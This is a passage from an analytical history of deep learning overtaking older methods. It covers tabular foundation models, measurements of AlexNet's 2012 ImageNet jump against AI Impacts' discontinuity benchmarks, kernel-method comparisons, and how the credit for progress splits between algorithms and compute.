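| Networks trained on the table itself | 33.9% | 8,260 |
| TabPFN | 34.5% | 2,773 |

They conclude that there is no dominant winner. But the comparison put TabPFN at a disadvantage, because it set that single model against the best of several tree models and the best of several networks. When the models were ranked individually, TabPFN had the best average rank. However, every method ran with its standard settings, and careful tuning might have helped the tree models. Tree models were also much faster than the networks trained on each table, and did best when the columns had lopsided distributions.

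Jiang and colleagues tested the second version of TabPFN, and newer versions have since appeared. In March 2026, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* stated that pretrained networks frequently beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized benchmarks. In September, *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) named TabPFN-2.5 and a rival, TabICLv2, as the best of these networks, based on the TabArena benchmark. *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling* (2026), from October, includes TabPFN-3 but still treats three boosted-tree programs as strong practical baselines. Pretrained networks therefore lead on small and medium-sized tables, but the evidence doesn't yet show an overtake on tables too large for them to read at once.

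### Why some fields switched early and others late

| Field | Overtake | Training data in a typical comparison | What the network replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2011 | 309 hours of calls | The acoustic model |
| Photographs | 2012 | 1.2 million labelled images | Nearly everything |
| Translation | 2016 | Tens of millions of words or more | At first one score, then everything |
| Go | 2016 | 30 million positions | The choice of moves and the judging of positions |
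| Tables | About 2025, in part | A few thousand rows | The whole learner |

The amount of data explains much of the difference in timing. Koehn and Knowles directly observed neural translation overtaking the older method as the training data grew, and tabular data, the last field to change, has the smallest datasets. TabPFN got around this shortage by training on artificial tables, which suggests that the shortage had been an obstacle. But data cannot explain why translation changed later than vision, because researchers had the text before they had a suitable network. The 386 million words that Koehn and Knowles used came from the 2013 contest, before anyone had a competitive neural system.

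The structure of the data explains much of that delay. Researchers had been able to use convolution on photographs since the 1980s. A translation differs from its source in length and word order, and Sutskever and colleagues started from the observation that the deep networks of the time could not map one sequence to another. Tables have even less structure for a network to use. Convolution detects patterns that depend on how pixels are arranged, but a table's columns can be shuffled without losing information. A filter that finds edges in one photograph will also find them in the next, but what a network learns about incomes in one table is little help with blood pressure in another.

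Whether a network could fit into an existing system mattered less. Speech groups had only one part to replace, yet Google took longer to bring networks into its speech products than into photo search, where it had little to replace. Being able to replace one part seems to have affected who made the change more than when it happened. Speech teams and Go programmers could keep most of what they had built, while the makers of phrase-based translation systems lost almost all of theirs.

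In Go and mathematics, networks took over tasks that people had only been able to do approximately, such as judging the value of a position or choosing a promising next step in a proof. The rules of Go and logic are already exact, so a network can't improve them.

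## How abrupt was it? Measuring the jump of 2012

The ImageNet contest is the best measure of how abruptly deep learning took over, because teams faced much the same test every year before and after AlexNet. *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, puts AlexNet three to six years ahead of the earlier trend. That is well short of the ten years the group counts as a substantial jump, but the calculation rests on very little data. The contest gives better evidence of a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The winner of 2011 made 9% fewer errors than the winner of 2010, while in the three years after AlexNet the winning error fell by about 40% a year.

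### The winning error, year by year

The table gives the best top-5 error among teams that used only the contest's own training photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues list the results up to 2014. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) gives the figure for 2015, and *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) gives the last two.

| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Share of errors removed | Fall in log error |
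|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 0.09 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 0.45 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 0.34 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.1 | 43% | 0.57 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 3.1 | 46% | 0.62 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 0.6 | 16% | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 0.7 | 25% | 0.28 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the previous year's error to the new one, calculated from unrounded errors. Halving the error gives the same value whether it starts at 30% or 3%.

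The error rate fell by far the most in 2012 when measured in percentage points, but on a logarithmic scale that year's drop ranks third, behind those of 2014 and 2015. Whether AlexNet looks like a jump therefore depends partly on the scale.

### Counting the jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce it:

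jump = (progress since the last point ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last point

Suppose a technology has been improving by two units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. If a new machine reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress at the old rate, or a jump of 95 years after subtracting the five that passed. Because of this subtraction, a field that stands still for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as having jumped. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

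The winning result improved by 2.4 points from 2010 to 2011, and AlexNet improved it by another 9.4 points in 2012. At the earlier rate, a gain of 9.4 points would have taken about 3.9 years. AlexNet achieved it in one year, which put it about three years ahead of the earlier trend.

AI Impacts doubts that raw error is the right scale, since going from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than going from 2% to 1%. It therefore repeated the calculation with the logarithm and the inverse of the error. The inverse is the average number of photographs a program labels per mistake, which was 3.5 in 2010, 3.9 in 2011 and 6.1 in 2012.

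| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Natural logarithm of the error | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4 years |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

The results would be about three, five and seven years with AlexNet's better-known error of 15.3%, for which the team also used photographs from outside the contest.

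### How much rests on two contests

AI Impacts' rules require at least two earlier data points, and the contest had exactly two, the winning results of 2010 and 2011. The measured size of the jump therefore depends on the difference between them, and AI Impacts admits that the shape of so short a trend is "entirely ambiguous".

The categories also changed. The organisers swapped 321 of the 1,000 for the 2011 contest and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012. This matters little, because researchers later ran their programs on the 2010 photographs too. The 2010 winner had an error rate of 28.2%, Sánchez and Perronnin reached 25.7% a year later, and AlexNet reached 17.0%. The same calculation gives jumps of about 2.5, 3.5 and 5 years.

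More importantly, progress with the older methods may have been slowing. AlexNet's closest rival in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than that of the 2011 winner. Without AlexNet, the best error rate would have fallen by only two points in two years. At that pace, the older methods would have needed about ten more years to reach AlexNet's 16.4%. The estimate rises to 13 years if we assume steady change in the logarithm of the error rate, and to 17 if we assume it in the inverse.

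AI Impacts' rules exclude this calculation because it uses a result from the same contest as AlexNet. But three contests are a better guide than two to how fast the older methods were improving. The new dog breeds may explain some of the stall. If the older methods' error was ten percentage points higher on the breeds than on the 90 categories they replaced, the overall error would have risen by 0.9 points.

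Russakovsky and colleagues list only 11 teams in the 2010 contest, four in 2011 and six in 2012, so progress depended on what one or two groups happened to try. The Xerox group cut its error from 33.6% to 25.8% between its first contest and its second. The Tokyo group went from 44.6% to 36.0% and then to 26.2%, so in 2012 it improved on its previous result by slightly more than AlexNet improved on the record. Large yearly gains were normal for teams that were still catching up, but AlexNet was unusual because it made a large gain over the best previous result.

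The ten-year threshold is also a strange test for an error rate. Even a program that made no mistakes in 2012 would have cut the error rate by only 25.8 points, a jump of 9.75 years, so no result could have counted as substantial on raw error. A ten-year jump required an error rate of 9.7% on the logarithmic scale and 13.3% on the inverse scale, so AlexNet's failure to reach the threshold carries some information only on those two scales.

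The jump looks bigger on a longer-running test, PASCAL VOC object detection. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes progress on it as slow between 2010 and 2012, with small gains from combining systems and varying known methods. The paper's network-based detector, R-CNN, then raised the best score on the 2010 version of the test from 40.4% to 53.7%. Assuming that took a year, it counts as a ten-year jump if earlier systems had been gaining less than about 1.2 points a year. This is plausible, since the paper calls the period a plateau. But R-CNN also learned from ImageNet, so some of its gain came from extra data.

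Three to six years is thus a reasonable estimate of the jump from the contest's record. An estimate of 15 years would not be obviously wrong, but a century is out of the question.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the same method to 38 trends, including the speed of messages across the Atlantic, the height of buildings and the power of explosives. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a hundred years or more.

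Many of these jumps came in noisy or sparse data, where a new point can land far from any line through the old ones. The researchers therefore judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a clear jump of at least a century. At the high end, nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead in the speed of a short message.

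These rates overstate how often technology in general jumps, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even among these trends, clear jumps equal to a century of progress occurred at a rate of only about 0.1% per trend per year, so finding one in a two-year-old contest would have been surprising.

AI Impacts also found that jumps occurred most often in features that are not the main purpose of a product, such as the size of a ship. An engineer can build an extremely large ship whether or not it is useful, as Isambard Kingdom Brunel did. Of the six trends that measured how well a product does its job, only two had a jump of at least ten years, and none had a jump of a hundred. ImageNet error is closer to these measures of performance, as is the strength of chess programs, the other AI trend in the collection, which had no jump of ten years between 1984 and 2018.

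Unlike explosive power, an error rate also has a floor. To make a jump equal to a century of progress on the logarithmic scale, AlexNet would have had to mislabel only about three of the 100,000 test photographs, even though about 0.3% of the official labels were wrong. Image recognition made no jump as large as the one nuclear weapons made in explosive power, but this is therefore only weak evidence that AI progress is unusually smooth.

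### A jump or a change of slope?

Progress stayed fast after AlexNet, which suggests that AlexNet was not a single lucky leap. The logarithm of the error fell by 0.09 in 2011, by 0.45 in 2012 and by a slightly higher average of 0.51 a year from 2013 to 2015.

If the winning error had kept falling at the pace of 2011, it would have been about 18% in 2015. If progress had returned to that pace after AlexNet's gain in 2012, the error would have been about 12.6%. The actual error was 3.6%. On a logarithmic scale, the one-off gain of 2012 accounts for about a fifth of the difference between 18% and 3.6%, and the faster pace afterwards accounts for the rest. The change is therefore better described as a faster rate of progress than as a single jump, although the estimate of the earlier rate rests on a single year.

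The faster pace was partly due to more people taking part. The number of teams grew from six in 2012 to 36 in 2014. But networks could also be improved in ways that had no equivalent in the older method. Kaiming He and colleagues, for instance, found that an ordinary network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18, even on the training photographs. They fixed this with shortcuts like those in Google's translation network, adding the input of each small group of layers to its output. A group with nothing useful to add can then learn to output zero, so that its input passes through unchanged. With these shortcuts, the top-1 error of the 34-layer network fell from 28.5% to 25.0%, and networks of up to 152 layers did better still. The winning entry of 2015 combined six such networks.

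Object detection shows the same pattern. R-CNN scored 53.3% on the 2012 version of PASCAL VOC, and two years later a detector built on He's network scored 73.8%, though with more training data. That gain was larger than R-CNN's gain over earlier methods, which had ended the plateau. Progress on ImageNet slowed after 2015, with the error rate falling by 16% in the first year and 25% in the second, but both drops were well above 2011's 9%.

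Changes of slope are common in the history of technology, and they tend to come with jumps. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material conducted electricity without resistance rose for decades by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1986 physicists found a new family of ceramic superconductors, the first of which was 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year another produced a jump of 140 years, and the average rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace suggests expecting more fast progress after a jump, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

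Records can also make progress look smoother than it is. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, points to batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Later networks would do much worse without it, yet the paper that introduced it lowered the best ImageNet error only from 4.94% to 4.82%. Greenblatt argues that the gain was small because researchers stop tuning once they have beaten the record. Stopping early would spread the benefit of one good idea over several later papers. The AlexNet team had less reason to do so, because it could not see its rivals' scores before the deadline.

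### Two curves that cross

A jump and a change of slope can have the same cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that an old method and a new one both improve with the amount of compute C, according to these formulas:

old error = 0.30 × C^(−0.05)

new error = 0.60 × C^(−0.20)

The new method starts with twice as many errors as the old one. But each tenfold increase in compute removes 37% of the new method's errors and only 11% of the old method's, so the two curves cross near C = 100.

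| Compute C | Old method | New method | Best error if researchers try both throughout | Best error if they first try the new method at C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21, then 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If researchers try both methods throughout, the best error follows the old method's curve until the two curves cross, then follows the new method's, so it changes slope but never jumps. If they ignore the new method until C = 1,000, the best error drops from 0.21 to 0.15 in a day. The technology is the same in both cases, so the jump comes from the delay in trying the new method.

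The jump is bigger when the new method has been neglected for longer. At C = 1,000, the old method would need almost a thousand times more compute to match the new one, and at C = 10,000, almost a million times more. If compute grew tenfold every two years, the jump would equal about six years of growth in the first case and twelve in the second.

Besides neglect, a missing capability can keep a steeper curve out of the record. Grace describes how aeroplanes overtook ships in crossing the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. Had it been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes didn't have the range for a non-stop crossing until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners. The record therefore jumped with a single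 flight of about 16 hours, although planes had been improving gradually for years. Anyone who had followed their speed and range separately could have predicted the jump.

Most computer vision groups had little interest in neural networks, and before ImageNet nobody had enough labelled photographs to train one like AlexNet. A smaller network entered in the 2010 or 2011 ImageNet contest might have spread the gain of 2012 over several years, but it might also have lost to Fisher vectors and confirmed the doubts about networks. In speech recognition, the networks of the 1990s did lose to other methods and confirm such doubts, years before deep networks cut the word error rate on telephone calls by about a third.

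Translation is a useful check because researchers in that field were testing both methods before the neural one overtook the other. On the English–German test that Sennrich charted, the best score without a neural system rose from 20.3 in 2013 to 20.9 in 2014 and 22.0 in 2015, the last from a statistical system that also modelled sentence structure. A neural system then scored 24.7 in 2016. By AI Impacts' formula this is a jump of about two years, somewhat smaller than AlexNet's three on raw error. Neglect cannot explain the jump, since the neural system had already been tested the year before, when it scored 18.9. The new method improved so fast that it went from below the old record to well above it between one yearly test and the next. Researchers using the older methods had about a year's notice, which gives some support to AI researcher Paul Christiano's view that people tend to notice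 a rising method before it overtakes the old one.

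## 2014 to 2026: experiments on whether compute or ideas made the difference

Computers got faster, labelled data grew and training methods improved over the same years, so the history alone can't show which change put neural networks ahead. Later experiments vary one factor at a time. Researchers have trained a network from 1989 with modern methods, run kernel methods on modern hardware, and measured how much compute new ideas save. The available compute seems to have determined how early a network like AlexNet could be built. But some methods made much better use of extra compute than others, and some ideas helped little until computers were powerful.

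### The rival explanations

The best-known case for compute is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). Sutton describes the same sequence in chess, Go, speech and vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. A general method based on search or learning overtakes the program as computation gets cheaper. Sutton partly blames the length of research projects. Computing usually becomes much cheaper slightly too late to help the current project, so researchers turn to human knowledge instead.

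This fits hand-written grammars and Fisher vectors well but kernel methods badly. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels contains less human knowledge about images than a convolutional network. Sutton mentions convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision networks still use, but does not explain why this built-in knowledge survived when the others did not.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) focuses more on the kind of computer than on its speed. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it happens to suit the machines and software of its time, whether or not it is the best idea. Until the mid-1990s AI researchers mostly programmed in LISP and Prolog, languages well suited to logic, and engineers designed much of the specialised AI hardware of the 1980s for the same kind of program. Ordinary processors fetch data from memory through a single channel, which slows down the large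 matrix multiplications in a neural network. Graphics processors, originally developed for video games, do these multiplications well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

Hooker goes too far in writing that it "simply wasn't possible" to train networks with several layers on ordinary processors, since LeNet-5 had several layers in 1998. The hardware lottery is also a better explanation for deep learning overtaking symbolic AI than for it overtaking kernel methods, because graphics processors speed up kernel methods too.

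*Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) gives labelled photographs and graphics processors as the two usual explanations for AlexNet's win.

Leech and colleagues argue that ideas made the difference. In their account, researchers misapplied statistical theory, concluded that a model with many weights would inevitably memorise its training data, and so used only small models. They also cite Arora and Zhang, who calculated that a reader who already knew the best practice of 2011 could be given a complete recipe for a network with 95% accuracy on ImageNet in only 1,032 bits, about as much information as a short text message. The missing ideas could therefore be stated briefly, although they may still have been hard to find.

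These explanations predict different results for experiments that nobody could run at the time. If only compute mattered, a kernel method should catch up on the same hardware. If ideas mattered a lot, modern training should improve an old network even when its size and data stay the same.

### A 1989 network with modern training

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy retrained the zip-code reader that LeCun's group had published in 1989. The network has 9,760 weights and was originally trained on 7,291 images of digits, each 16 by 16 pixels. Those images are probably lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST digits to the same size. Training had taken three days on a workstation in 1989. On Karpathy's laptop it took 90 seconds, about 3,000 times faster, without using the graphics processor. Students can repeat the exercise with Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of teaching notebooks.

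The rerun made 82 errors on 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 in the 1989 paper. Karpathy then updated the training one step at a time. Each of the four changes in the table adds to the ones before it.

| Version | Test errors out of 2,007 |
|---|---|
| Methods of 1989 | 82 |
| Error measured by the probability of the correct digit | 87 |
| A modern optimiser, which sets a separate step size for each weight | 72 |
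| Images shifted by up to one pixel | 43 |
| Dropout and rectified linear units | 32 |
| Methods of 1989, with 50,000 training digits | 54 |
| All the modern methods, with 50,000 training digits | 24 |

Modern methods removed 61% of the errors without a larger network or any new labelled digits, while seven times as much data removed 34%. Karpathy also tested extra compute on its own by letting the 1989 version make more passes through the same digits, but its results did not improve substantially.

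The biggest gain in Karpathy's experiment came from shifting the images. This is an old idea, and both LeCun's group and kernel researchers were training on distorted digits by 1998. Rectified units, which AlexNet's designers ranked highly, made no substantial difference when Karpathy tried them alone.

The improvements also needed more compute. The modern version makes 80 passes through the digits instead of 23, which would have taken the 1989 workstation ten days or more. Training the old methods on 50,000 digits took 100 passes, or five million images in all, which would have taken the workstation about three months. LeCun's group could have run the better methods in 1989 more easily than it could have trained on the extra data, even if somebody had labelled the digits for free.

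Karpathy had 33 years of hindsight and chose the changes while watching the test errors, so the 61% figure is somewhat inflated. He also kept the network tiny, and when he ran out of easy improvements at about 30 errors, he concluded that further progress would need a larger network, and therefore a bigger computer than was available in 1989.

Adding compute to an old design has had mixed results. It helped Cireşan's plain network set the MNIST record, but the largest one-layer speech networks that Maas and colleagues trained still did worse than Gaussian mixtures on one test.

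### Kernel methods with modern hardware

Kernel methods had a good excuse for losing, the size of the kernel matrix. Twenty hours of speech contain about 7.5 million frames, so the matrix would have 56 trillion entries. Lu, May and colleagues (2014), in *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods to Be As Good As Deep Neural Nets*, avoided the matrix with a technique that Rahimi and Recht had published in 2007, the work for which they later received the award at NIPS. It replaces each example x with D random features:

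φᵢ(x) = √(2/D) cos(ωᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a list of weights drawn at random from a bell curve, and bᵢ is a random shift. The dot product of two of these feature lists approximates the Gaussian kernel, and the approximation improves as D grows. A linear classifier can learn directly from the features, and its training time grows only in proportion to the number of examples. This amounts to a neural network with one very wide hidden layer whose first table of weights, W₁, stays random.

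Lu and colleagues compared these models with networks that had several hidden layers but no convolution.

| Task | Error, best kernel | Error, best network without convolution |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, with distorted copies | 0.85% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 42.2% | 43.3% |
| Bengali speech | 70.0% | 69.5% |
| Cantonese speech | 65.7% | 66.3% |

Kernel models and neural networks were about equally accurate. On a single graphics processor, a kernel model with 25,000 features trained in about five hours. A four-layer network took about as long, after twelve hours of pretraining. Kernel models also had only a few settings to tune. So by 2014 the size of the kernel matrix was no longer enough reason to prefer networks, and graphics processors gave networks no advantage over kernels.

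The comparison leaves out convolutional networks, the kind that had won in vision. Lu and colleagues explain that these networks contain prior knowledge of images and their own kernels don't, which is a fair reason to exclude them if the question is whether learned features beat fixed ones. But Cireşan's convolutional network had reached an error rate of 11.2% on CIFAR-10 two years earlier, about a quarter of the kernel's. The speech results are more impressive, although the training set was only 20 hours, compared with 309 hours for Microsoft's Switchboard network.

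#### Kernels with the structure of a network

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, gave a kernel the structure of a convolutional network. They built on a discovery about very wide networks. The more units a layer has, the less each weight has to change during training. At infinite width, with suitable starting weights and small steps, the hidden features effectively stay as they were at the random start. Training then gives the same predictions as a kernel method with this kernel:

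k(x, x′) = E ⟨∂f(x)/∂θ, ∂f(x′)/∂θ⟩

θ stands for all the weights, and ∂f(x)/∂θ lists how the output for image x would respond to a small change in each of them. The angle brackets are a dot product, and E is an average over random starting weights. Two images count as similar if the same changes to the weights would push their outputs in the same direction. This "neural tangent kernel" depends on the network's design but not on the training data, so researchers can use it to compare learned features with frozen ones within the same design.

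The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10, without distorted copies. Pooling here means averaging each filter's responses over the whole image before the final decision.

| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

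With three layers, the kernels are more accurate than the networks, though the three-layer network without pooling never fit its training images and may have trained badly. Without pooling, going from three layers to 21 raises the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but doesn't improve the kernel's. Extra layers let a network build new features from those it has already learned, which a kernel with frozen features can't do.

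Even so, most of the gap in accuracy between kernels and convolutional networks had little to do with learned features. Lu's Gaussian kernel classified 58% of these photographs correctly, and Arora's best kernel, which used convolution and pooling, classified 77%. Both operations are based on ideas about images, and they helped kernels almost as much as they helped networks.

In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) added the other standard technique, expanding the training set from 50,000 photographs to a million with altered copies. They reached 91.2% accuracy, a record for a pure kernel method, but a network of the same design had reached 96.0%. The gap was still about five points, which at this level of accuracy means the kernel made more than twice as many errors.

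Learned features probably explain part of what remains. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, 2020) found that large training steps and weight decay break the correspondence between a network and its kernel. Adlam and colleagues reproduce accuracies from that study, in which networks trained this way score between 1.7 and 4.1 points higher than networks trained with small steps and no weight decay.

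More data might close some of the gap, since the kernels' error was still falling steadily on the largest datasets that Adlam's group tried. But the computation required is prohibitive. On one graphics processor, comparing every pair of images in CIFAR-10 takes less than a minute with a Gaussian kernel and about 300 hours with the best convolutional kernel. ImageNet has about 20 times as many images, and therefore 400 times as many pairs, and each pair would take about 2,400 times as long at the usual resolution. The convolutional kernel would need nearly 300 million hours. Training AlexNet took about 290 processor-hours on two much older cards.

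Kernels do better where data is scarcer and nobody has found the right structure for a network. On a benchmark for designing proteins for gene therapy, Adlam's kernels beat the best published results on three of six tests and lost on the other three.

#### Kernels that learn their features

A kernel doesn't have to stay fixed, either. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, let the data reshape the measure of similarity:

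k(x, z) = exp(−γ √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z)))

The table M determines how much each input, and each combination of inputs, counts towards the distance between two examples, and γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. At first M treats all inputs alike. The program fits an ordinary kernel machine f, then updates M:

M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how strongly the prediction for x responds to each input, so inputs that affect the predictions get more weight in the next round. The program repeats the two steps a few times.

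In one demonstration, Radhakrishnan and colleagues put a small star in the corner of photographs of planes and trucks, white for one class and black for the other. The kernel machine classified all its training images correctly from the start, but its test accuracy was only 55.8%. After several rounds, it had learned to detect the star, and its test accuracy was 100%.

On 121 tabular datasets, the method averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel with M left unchanged and 79.4% for neural networks. It took 40 minutes to run on the whole collection, while the networks took five hours. The modest 1.6-point gap between the two kernels is the clearest measure of what learning the features added. Neural networks were also at their weakest on tabular data at the time. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that their kernel learns only the equivalent of a network's first layer,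 and they don't test it on a large photograph or speech benchmark. Their results do show that a model can learn features without backpropagation. The SVM was thirty years old by then, and few kernel researchers had tried anything similar at scale.

### Dividing the credit

Researchers have also measured ideas by the compute they save. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019 (quoted in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). That saving would cut AlexNet's six days of training on two graphics cards to a little over three hours. Computing power that doubles every two years grows about elevenfold in seven years, so by this measure ideas improved faster than chips. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) attributes progress on ImageNet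 about equally to better algorithms and growth in compute.

Estimates like these usually rest on a simple model, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) writes as

C = A × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. In this model a good idea is worth the same factor on a small computer as on a large one.

Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption on language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's group took a small transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models, and removed improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, including the move from the older recurrent design (LSTM) to the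 transformer, they made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements overlapped.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at increasing sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating this trend gives a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, and in the hundreds at those of 2023. They attribute 88% of the gains they can account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose value depends on how much compute is used: the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text.

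*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this evidence against the simple model conclusive, which is too strong. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond that size. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. The earlier study looked for effects of this kind in published results and judged them negligible. A controlled experiment is better evidence than a fit to models that differ in many ways at once, but the exact factors could easily be wrong.

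Evidence from vision gives some support to the general finding. Karpathy remarks that shortcuts between layers and normalisation, two of the most important ideas after AlexNet, matter only in networks much larger than the one from 1989. The 44-fold saving may therefore understate how much the ideas of 2012 to 2019 helped the largest networks, because it measures their effect at AlexNet's level of accuracy.

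When the value of an idea depends on scale, nobody can divide the credit between the idea and compute into fixed shares. Take the two invented methods from the discussion of abruptness. At a compute of 100, both have an error of 0.24. At 10,000, the old method has an error of 0.19 and the new one 0.10. A field that moves from the old method at 100 to the new one at 10,000 therefore reduces its error by 0.14. The change of method accounts for none of that reduction if it is counted before the increase in compute, and for 0.09 if it is counted after.

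| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to the idea |
|---|---|---|
| More compute first, then the new method | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| New method first, then more compute | 0.14 | 0 |

The total improvement is the same, but the idea gets most of the credit in one case and none in the other. Someone who tried the new method at a compute of 100 would reasonably have reported that it made no difference. In 1998 the best convolutional networks and the best SVMs likewise performed about equally well on MNIST.

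### The earliest date for AlexNet

It is more useful to ask what held AlexNet back in any given year than who deserves the credit. AlexNet took six days to train on two GTX 580 cards. The table uses the peak speeds of Nvidia's earlier gaming cards to estimate how long the same training would have taken on them. Speeds are in billions of operations per second, with a multiplication and an addition counted as two operations.

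| Card | Released | Peak speed | Memory | Time on two cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX | November 2006 | 346 | 0.75 GB | 27 days |
| GTX 280 | June 2008 | 622 | 1 GB | 15 days |
| GTX 480 | March 2010 | 1,345 | 1.5 GB | 7 days |
| GTX 580 | November 2010 | 1,581 | 3 GB | 6 days (actual) |

On these figures, two of the best gaming cards of late 2006 could have trained AlexNet in just under a month. In practice, the earliest anyone could have done this was 2007, when Nvidia released CUDA, its general programming language for the cards.

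Memory would have been tight. Training stores three numbers for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights (the weight, its derivative and its last step), which takes about 0.36 gigabytes on each of two cards. That leaves about half of an 8800 GTX's memory for the images, so the programmer would have had to use smaller batches, which would have slowed training somewhat. Older cards also tended to reach a smaller fraction of their peak speed. If they were only half as efficient as the GTX 580, the 8800 GTX would have needed 55 days and the GTX 280 about a month, which moves the date to 2008.

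Before graphics processors, almost no one had the hardware to run the experiment. Cireşan's group found that a GTX 280 graphics processor was about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor, so one ordinary processor of that period would have taken more than three years to train AlexNet. At the rate of improvement that Simard and colleagues reported, a processor from 1998 would have taken well over a century.

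From about 2008 to 2010, the limit was data. The ImageNet contest's 1.2 million labelled photographs became available only in 2010, and a network of AlexNet's size would almost certainly have memorised the 9,000 photographs in Caltech 101.

By the spring of 2010, a team could have had both the ImageNet photographs and graphics cards able to train AlexNet in about a week. Some ideas were still missing, since rectified linear units appeared only that year and dropout in 2012. AlexNet's designers did not report how much dropout improved accuracy. But AlexNet later beat the winner of the 2010 ImageNet competition by 11 percentage points on the same photographs, so a smaller, cruder convolutional network without dropout could have been several points less accurate and still won.

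Disbelief and missing ideas therefore account for about two years of delay after 2010, much less than hardware does. But disbelief also delayed the data. Labelling ImageNet took only two years once Li's team found paid workers online, so a field with more confidence in large models might have had the labelled photographs sooner.

Progress in speech recognition was limited by hardware and by the assumption that a network could not predict thousands of context-dependent states, not by a lack of data. Dahl's small experiment, which undermined that assumption, would probably have run on 2007 graphics cards.

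## 2018 to 2026: the case in arguments about a sudden new paradigm

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), deep networks trained first to predict text. Some researchers expect LLMs to improve steadily until they outdo people at nearly everything. Others expect a different method to appear and overtake LLMs, perhaps within a couple of years of anyone taking it seriously. Both camps have cited deep learning's own rise in support of their view.

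### Can a crowded field be taken by surprise?

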